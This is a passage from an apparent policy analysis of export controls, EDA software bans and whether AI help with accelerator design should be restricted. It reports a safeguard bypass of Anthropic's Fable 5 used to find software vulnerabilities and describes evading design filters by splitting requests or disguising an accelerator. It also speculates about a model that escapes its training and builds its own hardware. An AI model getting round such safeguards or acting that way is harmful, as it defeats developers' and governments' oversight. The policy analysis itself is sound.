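Richardson and Aarne also doubt that the earlier EDA limits did as much damage as people think. Huawei lost its design software and its access to TSMC's factories in the same period, and losing the foundry would have stopped production of its advanced chips in any case. The United States had never restricted EDA software without also restricting hardware, so nobody could separate the two effects.

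The 2025 ban came closer to a clean test. The consultant Stewart Randall wrote in TechNode (2025) that new sales had reportedly stopped and Chinese customers had lost much of their access to technical support, but that the tools they had already licensed kept working. Investors expected local suppliers to gain, and shares in two of them, Primarius and Semitronix, rose 20% in a day, according to *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump* (Liao, 2025). The ban lasted little more than a month, according to The Wire China. That is too short to show how many chips a longer ban would have delayed. Share prices measure expectations rather than sales, and Randall gives no count of delayed designs.

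Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens made over 90% of EDA sales in China in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. That decline was slow, given that China had at least 60 EDA companies of its own. Most of those companies' proven tools were for analog chips or older processes, and Huawei's Ascend chips still relied on imported software. Randall's explanation for the slow pace is that EDA tools improve when customers use them on real projects and find the faults. A ban therefore first harms Chinese chip designers by forcing them onto worse tools, but it also helps Chinese toolmakers by giving them those customers.

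Chinese suppliers have been filling the gaps since then. Empyrean came under state control a week after the United States blacklisted it in December 2024, as TrendForce's *China’s EDA Giant Empyrean Technology Shifts Control to State-Owned Company* (2024) reports. Li (2026) writes in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* that the company's latest acquisitions are meant to strengthen its tools for verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation.

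In November 2026 Huawei's partner Phlexing announced that the two companies had connected several Chinese chip-design tools and tested them on a real chip project. One Phlexing program calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of a chip's wires, and another checks its power supply, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). The partners added 27 functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan 30 more for 2027, according to 凤凰网's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026). Neither article names the chip or its manufacturing process, so it is hard to tell whether the tools are ready for an advanced accelerator. Phlexing's chairman called the connection the industry's first successful one of its kind, which suggests that Chinese designers could not previously complete a project this way. In June, analysts quoted in Cao's *Can Huawei’s breakthrough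 help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (2026) thought that breaking American dominance would be far from easy.

### Do restrictions speed up substitution?

Critics argue that export controls push China to replace foreign technology sooner than it otherwise would. Chinese governments had urged companies to buy local chips and equipment for decades, with disappointing results, because the foreign products were better. The fear of losing access to those products gave companies their own reason to switch.

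The best figures for this argument are for chipmaking equipment. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Chinese suppliers held 10–15% of their home market before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. It also cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026. *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Huawei's chairman credited the American bans with letting China's chip industry truly grow, though Huawei has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that its bans backfire.

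Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so selling freely doesn't prevent substitution. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives the example of Tesla, which helped build a Chinese supply chain for electric cars that now serves its competitors. China had also started its major chip-independence programme by 2014, eight years before the broad American controls, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it.

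The equipment figures probably reflect some effect of the controls, since the share rose much faster after 2022 than during the earlier years of subsidies. But the subsidies continued, and CSIS thinks the gains were mostly in equipment for older processes. Chinese companies' rising share of China's AI chip market is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it can rise when they make more chips or when buyers can't get Nvidia's. Huawei's output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's.

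Reinsch and Junusova see a slow decline in the American share of the market for design and EDA tools, but they think shortages of skilled workers and poor enforcement threaten the United States more than Chinese customers replacing American products. Customers could replace AI design help much more quickly. A company that changes its EDA software has to retrain engineers and recheck its tools against the foundry's data, whereas an agent that works with one language model can often switch to another within days.

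## What rules already cover AI help with chip design?

US officials wrote their export rules with goods, blueprints and software in mind. The rules cover a model's help with chip design only if that help fits one of those categories, and lawyers disagree about how well it fits. AI companies have added their own limits, and one of Anthropic's mentions accelerator design.

### When is a chip design controlled?

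Suppose an engineer at a company in Shanghai asks an American company's model for the RTL of an AI accelerator. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, determine whether the American company needs a licence to answer. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information for developing, producing or using a controlled item. The first question is therefore whether the accelerator is a controlled item.

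The Bureau scores an accelerator by its total processing performance. This is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold, set in October 2023, is 4,800. The multiply-and-add unit described earlier does two operations per clock tick on 8-bit numbers, so its score at 1 gigahertz is tiny:

```
one unit:                0.002 trillion operations a second x 8 bits  =  0.016
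units needed for 4,800:  4,800 / 0.016                                =  300,000
```

A chip with a score as low as 1,600 can also fall under the controls if it fits that performance into a small enough area. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. The Orin Nano, which Architect Labs compared Redwood against, scores at most about 540. The engineer's accelerator probably isn't a controlled item if it's similar to Redwood, but a rival to the H100 certainly is.

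The regulations count design work and layouts as development, so on any ordinary reading RTL for a controlled chip is information for developing it. But they cover only information "required" for the controlled item, meaning information peculiarly responsible for the item reaching the controlled performance. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the underlying statute uses a different word, "necessary". A complete accelerator design should meet either test. A single multiply-and-add unit probably wouldn't meet the stricter "required" test, because phones and hearing aids contain the same circuit. Requests that fall between these two are harder to classify, such as one for a network that lets 300,000 units share data without waiting.

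### Can a model's answer be an export?

An engineer who emails a controlled design to Shanghai has exported it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the same holds when a model writes the design, because the legal definitions depend on what the information is, not on who or what produced it. To test whether this matters in practice, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers for controlled information about military equipment. Every model supplied some in at least one category, even though the testers did not try to bypass its safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. Military equipment also falls under separate regulations, so the result supports the argument about chips only by analogy.

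An export also needs an exporter. The engineer in Shanghai is the recipient, and a model isn't a legal person. Just Security concludes that the most defensible candidate is the company that developed and runs the model, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could owe a penalty even if the engineer tricked the model into answering. This reasoning doesn't carry over to open-weight models, because if the engineer has downloaded the weights and runs the model there, the answer never leaves the building in Shanghai.

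The best counterargument rests on how the Bureau has treated cloud computing. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Bureau took the view that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Someone who runs a simulator on an American server, for example, supplies a design and gets back a result. A company could argue that a language model is another remote tool and that the customer does the designing.

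That argument is convincing when the engineer pastes in 20,000 lines of RTL and asks why one signal arrives late. It is much less convincing when the engineer types a paragraph and gets back 20,000 lines of RTL, because nearly all the design information then comes from the American side. When Just Security published its analysis, neither the Bureau nor the State Department, which handles the military rules, had issued authoritative guidance.

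### Public designs

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes published technology and software from the regulations, except for certain encryption software and files that a machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. A finished chip layout is also a file made for a factory's machines, but the section makes no specific exception for it.

Material on a website open to everyone counts as published. If the engineer asks for the code of ITA, the attention accelerator that GPT-6 Astra rebuilt from its pins, the model can repeat that code because it is already public. That does not extend to a faster variant of ITA, which nobody has published. According to Just Security, public access to a model does not by itself make an answer "published", since the company sends each answer to one person.

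A company may need a licence to send a new accelerator design privately to one engineer in Shanghai, but may not need one to post the same design online for anyone to download without restrictions. The exemption for published designs protects open research and debate, and it would be hard to narrow it for chips without affecting the public processor designs that universities and hobbyists use.

### Who is asking, and what for?

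If the engineer works for Huawei, a new design for a processor far below the performance thresholds could still need a licence, because Huawei is on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need licences even for many ordinary American products.

Whether an export needs a licence can depend as much on its purpose as on the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for any item under the regulations when the exporter knows that it is going to one of the restricted uses. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company can't avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious signs. Suppose the engineer uploads confidential process files from an advanced Chinese factory and asks the model to fit a design to them. The company's systems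 then hold strong evidence of the purpose, but it isn't clear whether a company "knows" something that only its model has processed, because courts and regulators developed the idea of knowledge for people and for firms whose employees read the documents.

Export controls can also apply to sharing within the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons. Some controls don't cover deemed exports, and the 2023 rules on advanced accelerators largely left them out.

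AI laboratories with many foreign employees still have reason to care, because their internal models may be more capable and less guarded than the public ones. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defence companies already use, with logs of what people ask, staff screening and regular audits. OpenAI's hardware team would need a similar plan for any controlled parts of Jalapeño's design, whether an agent or an engineer wrote them.

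The table applies all this to different versions of the request from Shanghai:

| What the engineer asks for | Does the company need a licence? | How clear is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Published code of an open accelerator | No | Clear |
| New RTL for a small, slow processor | Probably not | Fairly clear, unless the company knows of a restricted use |
| The same RTL, for Huawei | Yes, if the answer is an export | Clear about Huawei, less so about the answer |
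| New RTL for a complete accelerator above the threshold | Probably yes | The definitions point that way, but the Bureau has not confirmed it |
| One circuit for such an accelerator | Depends on the circuit | Unclear |
| Advice on the engineer's own RTL | Depends on how much the model adds | Unclear |

Even where the rules are clear, they are hard to apply. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can disguise. According to Just Security, developers can't reliably check each answer, would severely limit their models by refusing everything that might be controlled, and risk breaking the law if they do neither.

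### The controls on EDA software

The rules for conventional chip-design software are more definite, but narrower than often assumed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published a rule on August 15, 2022, that placed export controls on software specially designed for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. The Bureau called these transistors key to chipmaking processes of 3 nanometres and below. The control took effect that October and followed an agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls.

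TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, one of which OpenAI used for Jalapeño, still use an older type of transistor, as do SMIC's processes. The 2022 rule therefore covers tools for a generation of chips that Chinese foundries can't yet make in volume. It also applies much more clearly to layout software than to a language model. A model that writes RTL works at a stage before anyone has to choose a transistor type, so it is hard to call the model "specially designed" for a particular type. An agent that a software company builds into its gate-all-around layout tools could be covered along with the tools.

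In May 2025 the Bureau imposed a much broader halt through letters to the EDA companies. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that the Bureau withdrew this licence requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. The sequence suggests that the halt was partly leverage in a trade dispute, which makes it a poor guide to what the government considers dangerous about design software. The reversal did not remove the 2022 rule or the restrictions on listed companies such as Huawei.

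The US government enforces those restrictions. In July 2025, the same month as the reversal, Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million in penalties for selling EDA tools to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015. A company that sells design agents has to check its customers in the same way. The law is clearer here than for a general chatbot, because the company delivers licensed software to a customer named in a contract.

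### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and restricted access to whole models. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer because it had no other way to ensure compliance.

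Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau tell a company it needs a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The Bureau can impose this licence requirement immediately by letter, without public consultation. It had never before applied the requirement to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons.

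The letter gave no reason for the limits, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which draws on a copy obtained by Bloomberg. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. The company said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the method as more serious, saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", as quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Both accounts are about cybersecurity and neither mentions chip design. The letter also did not name any item that the models might help to develop.

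The limits lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations after "significant progress", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick confirmed that the models no longer needed a licence, including for deemed exports, in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

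The withdrawal left open whether the order had been lawful. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control: a model's weights, certain kinds of output, and any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. Outputs fit if they are information for developing a controlled item, and access to the running model fits worst. Harvard Law Review points out that the Bureau said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. The department could reply that outsiders can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to enough questions. But the deemed-export rule excludes executable programs, even though they can also be reverse-engineered.

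An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. Congress has also considered a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the Bureau does not already have that power.

For chip design, the output theory matters most. Lutnick's letter drew only a weak connection between two general-purpose models and a specific controlled item. A letter about accelerator design could name the item, the information and the country, which would give it a much stronger legal basis. The department has also shown it can act within a day and without giving reasons. A company that wants to avoid such a letter has an incentive to restrict chip-design help before it is ordered to.

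### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest American rule concerns chips that Chinese companies use remotely. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule took effect on November 19.

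Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined processing performance of 12 million, counting linked data centres together. With the H100's score of about 15,800, we can work out what that means:

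```
12,000,000 / 15,800  =  about 760 H100s
```

The rule could badly hurt a company training a frontier model, which needs far more than 760 H100s, but a chip-design team needs far fewer. If the model runs on a single GPU, several hundred agents working overnight would probably stay below the limit. The licence requirement applies to the chips, and the rule does not treat a model's answers as exports. None of the changes listed in the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concerns EDA software or design agents.

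The November rule also tightens a check that bears more directly on AI-designed chips. Foundries and packaging companies already had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted data-centre accelerator unless someone showed otherwise. The rule leaves designers fewer ways to overcome that presumption if they or their parent companies are based in certain countries. If the engineer in Shanghai gets a complete accelerator design from a model and sends the layout to a foundry in Taiwan, the foundry has to treat the chip as restricted whether a person, an American model or a downloaded Chinese model wrote the RTL. The check doesn't depend on the argument about outputs, but it also doesn't affect chips that SMIC makes in China.

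The same rule formally removed the control on model weights, so the control list no longer has a category for them. The Biden administration had created the control in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, but the government never enforced it.

### China's side

China's Ministry of Commerce said on November 17 that it firmly opposed the remote-access rule, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. China also has export controls that can cover AI. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its catalogue of restricted technologies, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok.

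Controls on Chinese models would matter to chip designers elsewhere, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But the controls would have to apply before a developer releases a model's weights. DeepSeek has already released the weights of V4-Pro, and Tao reports that open-source software can run the model on several configurations of Huawei's Ascend chips.

### What the AI companies restrict

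The engineer in Shanghai would probably break an AI company's terms before breaking any law. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic doesn't offer its models there either, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever that company is based. These bans are much simpler to apply than export law because nobody has to decide whether the model's answer counts as controlled technology. They fail when the user hides behind a foreign address or an intermediary, much as Huawei used an intermediary to buy wafers from TSMC.

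Ordinary customers elsewhere can get a great deal of help with chip design. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes the clearest restriction, automatic filters that target the design of machine-learning accelerators. It is hard to tell how much these filters block, because a later version, Fable 5.1, scored highest on both Build-A-Chip-Bench and Wang and colleagues' accelerator benchmark. Either the filters let such work through, Anthropic had changed them, or the testers had special access.

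AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger protections, cover chip design only indirectly. In their 2025 versions, none of the three leading companies listed it as a capability to watch, but all three watched for AI that speeds up AI research, each with its own measure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework reserved its most severe level for a model that could, for example, deliver a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's highest threshold for AI research was a roughly thousandfold rise in effective compute in one year.

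A model could take over all of chip design without that alone taking it past Anthropic's or OpenAI's threshold. Better chips count towards effective compute, so a model's chip designs could help it cross Anthropic's threshold, but they would contribute very little because even instant chip design would shorten a year of AI progress by only about a month. That is also far short of OpenAI's factor of five.

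By contrast, one level in Google DeepMind's framework applied to a model that could fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. The engineers who design TPUs might count as such a team, depending on how the wording is interpreted. If they do, a model that could replace them would reach the level even if AI progress hardly sped up.

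## Should AI help with chip design be restricted?

US export rules and AI companies' safety frameworks cover AI help with chip design mostly by accident, and hardly anyone has publicly debated whether it needs its own rule. Anthropic filters some requests about accelerator design. Most of the arguments for and against restrictions come from older disputes over export controls, encryption software and recursive self-improvement. Those arguments apply only partly, because a finished chip design still has to be manufactured in a factory.

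### Acting before models are good at it

One argument for restriction, drawn from the debate over recursive self-improvement, is that it would be easier and more effective now than later. The best agent scored only 16.6% on Build-A-Chip-Bench, so customers would lose little if a company blocked such work today. If the company waits until agents can finish most designs, engineers will depend on them. Open-weight models may also have caught up by then, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

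How much time an early restriction would buy depends on who takes part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that American AI companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post about Amodei's proposals. If one American company refused to help design accelerators, its customers could switch to a rival. If all of them refused, a Chinese design team would wait six to twelve months for a Chinese model of the same ability. That delay, about a quarter to a half of the 22 months Jalapeño needed from first RTL to commercial use, would be useful to a government that had a plan for using it.

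### Chips as a point of control

Supporters of export controls point out that governments can count AI chips far more easily than programs, because the chips are physical, come from a few factories and draw a lot of electricity. If AI models help many more companies design these chips, regulators will have more products and buyers to track.

One reply is that the control depends on foundries, memory and lithography machines, which a model cannot supply. This is convincing for leading-edge chips, since Huawei has excellent designers but its output is still small.

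This argument is less convincing for rules that depend on a performance score. The United States scores a chip by how much arithmetic it can do, but a chip generating text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Suppose an accelerator scores 4,800 but uses only 30% of its arithmetic units while generating text. A designer could remove the idle units, which would lower the score to 1,440, below even the lower threshold of 1,600, and sell a chip that generates text just as fast. Human engineers can do this too, and the fast memory would still be hard to buy, but an AI agent would make it cheaper to design a separate chip for each threshold and each model.

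### Slowing the loop

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. In November, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

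That acceleration almost certainly came from software, because few chips designed with AI help were in use yet. Even instant chip design would speed up AI progress only slightly, so restricting AI help with chip design would do very little to slow that progress. The exception is if a software feedback loop is so close to sustaining itself that a small contribution from hardware would be enough to make it do so.

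Restricting AI help with kernels would have a faster effect than restricting help with accelerator design, since a better kernel can reach every installed chip within days. But it would also do far more harm, because universities, hospitals and small companies need kernels to run any model efficiently.

### Who would lose from a restriction?

An overly broad filter would deprive engineers who design phones, radios and hearing aids of a useful tool. Small companies would probably lose more than large ones. OpenAI and Google can use internal models to help design their own chips, so restricting the public models would hold back startups that compete with them without affecting their own work.

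A government could close that gap by restricting internal use as well, but that would affect the teams behind Jalapeño and Google's TPUs. Those teams make AI cheaper to run, which saves electricity and lowers prices. Lower running costs also let a company run more AI researchers on the same budget, so people worried about faster AI progress will see a risk in the savings that customers want.

Checking chips also takes much the same skills as designing them. To check a chip, AI agents write tests, search for timing faults and prove that a netlist matches its Verilog. A filter that blocked all work on accelerators would block these checks too, and the people who still built accelerators would check them less thoroughly.

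### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to control a technology that people can write down and copy. For much of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption software, and usually got one only if they limited the key to 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French student Damien Doligez found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys that Americans could use within the country would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long.

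Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, got around the export controls on encryption by publishing its source code as a printed book, which the rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe scanned a later edition and rebuilt the program. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held that its source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. People also exchange ideas about chip design in Verilog source code, so a ban on publishing accelerator designs would probably lead to a similar lawsuit.

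In 2015, researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weak encryption keys introduced to comply with US export rules in the 1990s, long after those rules were relaxed, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them. A company that deliberately made a model worse at hardware could cause similar problems if engineers later relied on that model to check their chips.

Opponents of restriction can fairly conclude from this history that honest companies bear most of the burden when governments control information. It is much weaker evidence that a restriction on chips would fail, because the volunteers who scanned Zimmermann's book had a working program once they compiled the code, while someone who downloads a perfect accelerator design still needs masks, wafers, memory and a foundry willing to take the order.

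### One matrix unit in two products

Any restriction has to separate accelerator design from the rest of chip design, and a single circuit is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a matrix-multiply unit made of 64 rows and 64 columns of the multiply-and-add units described earlier, running at 1 gigahertz. A phone might use two copies to sharpen photographs and recognise speech. A data-centre accelerator would use dozens:

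```
one matrix unit:   64 x 64 x 0.016  =  a score of about 66
phone chip:         2 copies        =  about 131
accelerator:       74 copies        =  about 4,850 (US threshold: 4,800)
```

The Verilog for the matrix unit is identical in both products. In a well-written design, the engineer can change the number of copies of the unit by editing one line after the conversation ends. A model given only the request for the unit cannot determine which product it is for, and the engineer may not know either.

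A filter could instead look for the parts that only a large chip needs, such as the network that feeds 74 units at once, the controller for high-bandwidth memory or the links to other chips. This would work better, although makers of graphics cards and network switches need similar parts. An engineer could also easily evade the filter by asking for each part in a separate conversation or by describing the accelerator as a video processor.

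False alarms would be common even with a good filter. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 requests about matrix units come from people designing a restricted accelerator, and that the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the others:

```
restricted requests blocked:      20 x 90%  =   18
ordinary requests blocked:     9,980 x  5%  =  499
```

About 97% of the blocked requests would then be harmless. These rates are invented, but the result would be similar whenever ordinary requests greatly outnumber restricted ones, as they surely do here.

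### Removing a skill from the model

A developer can also try to leave a skill out of a model instead of filtering requests. The Chinese company Moonshot did this for cyberattacks by removing material about them from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor had scored 33%. The removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. The effect looks bigger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the test.

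This approach suits models released with open weights, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was. People who download such a model can retrain it to stop refusing, often at little cost, but to restore a missing skill they have to find the relevant material and train the model on it.

A small loss of skill could also matter more in chip design than in hacking, because a design has to get through many stages. The agent in the earlier example, which got each of eight stages right 80% of the time, finished 17% of its designs. At 75% per stage, it would finish 10%.

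However, users could undo much of this. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, agents succeeded far more often when they had a working accelerator to adapt. Several accelerator designs are public, so a user could supply much of the missing knowledge by pasting one into the conversation. Writing RTL also relies on general programming and arithmetic skills, which no developer would want to remove.

### What the proposed laws and treaties would reach

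The broadest proposals in late 2026 cover advanced AI as a whole, and most would affect chip design only indirectly.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department has set safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that the bill was unlikely to pass. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement alone, which might win some Republican support.

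The full bill also bans any system with one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. A model that could only design chips would hardly "greatly accelerate" AI research, because a faster design cycle adds so little. But it might "automate" part of it, if a court decided that designing AI chips counts as AI research and development. The critic in Reason objects that "automate" already covers today's models, as the sponsors themselves describe them. On that reading, the bill would ban those models entirely, including the best chip-design agents. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, does not mention chip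 design, but it lists export controls among the ways to prevent superintelligence abroad.

Sanders had already introduced a bill in March 2026 to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws on the dangers of AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would limit where companies can install accelerators, regardless of who designed them.

Amodei opposes a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pacing of the frontier. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not affect most chip designers. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next one.

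Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It's unclear whether chip design counts as such research. A better accelerator makes a model cheaper and faster to run, but it makes the next one more capable only if the company spends the savings on training. Even if the wait covers chip design, 14 days is about 2% of a 22-month chip cycle, and 90 days is about 13%.

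Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short even for software. Häggström roughly assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, which asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request concerns the speed of AI development as a whole, so it would affect chip design only if the tools measured or limited hardware.

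The proposal that applies most directly to chip design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the size of training runs, which governments would verify by tracking AI chips and how people use them. The treaty would also restrict hardware and algorithm research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. It would probably restrict the design of much more efficient accelerators, because they would let someone do more with fewer chips. Applying this restriction regardless of who does the design avoids having to decide how much help from AI is too much, but it would also restrict human engineers.

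### Why researchers doubt red lines

A red line is a specific ability or event that is meant to trigger a halt. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but many doubted that anyone could define a useful red line for it. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the survey and raises a similar problem with measurements of automation, because it is unclear what value should count as too high.

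It is hard to write a rule on AI chip design that is both easy to check and aimed at the real danger. "No AI may design a chip with a score above 4,800" is fairly easy to check, but a company could comply with it and still automate all of its software research, where the self-improvement loop is faster. "No AI may contribute to recursive self-improvement through hardware" addresses the danger more directly, but it might forbid an AI from fixing a bug in a memory controller.

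Conitzer ran into a related difficulty in October 2026, in a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One person declined to take part because they couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others proposed conditions ranging from stronger cybersecurity to a guarantee that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. They also had trouble agreeing on what recursive self-improvement is, including whether a process still counts if people have to keep supplying the AI with hardware. OpenAI's work on Jalapeño may already qualify if human help is allowed; otherwise, the chip loop won't qualify until robots run the factories.

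Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding instead of the AI system's abilities. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development that depends on the work stops until they can. The proposal is aimed at AI research, but the method would suit chips, where design reviews are already normal. An engineer who accepted a smaller matrix unit from an agent would have to explain why it still gives the right answer. The audit would not show whether the chip should exist, and it would slow down the overnight work that makes agents attractive.

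### Six options

The main options differ in which of the three worries they would do anything about:

| Option | Reproduction | Acceleration | Spread to restricted buyers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Very little | Almost none | A delay of months | Blocks many ordinary engineers |
| Access for verified customers only | Some, if the AI system can't pass the check | None | Moderate, until a shell company signs up | Identity checks for hobbyists and startups |
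| Export licences | None | Almost none | Some, for complete designs from American companies | Expert review of individual answers |
| Checks at foundries | Strong against an unknown buyer | None | Strong outside China, none at SMIC | Delays for new chip companies |
| Reporting of AI-led chip projects | Early warning at best | Better evidence, no delay | Little | Paperwork and risk to trade secrets |
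| No special rule | Existing checks only | None | Existing controls only | A late start if models improve quickly |

If AI models refused to help with chip design, this would stop people who use a company's hosted model and ask openly, mainly students, hobbyists and small firms. It would not stop anyone with a capable open-weight model, or AI companies' own engineers if their internal models don't refuse. Trained refusals are also poor protection against a model reproducing itself by helping to build its own hardware, because that worry is about a system that has stopped doing what its developers trained it to do.

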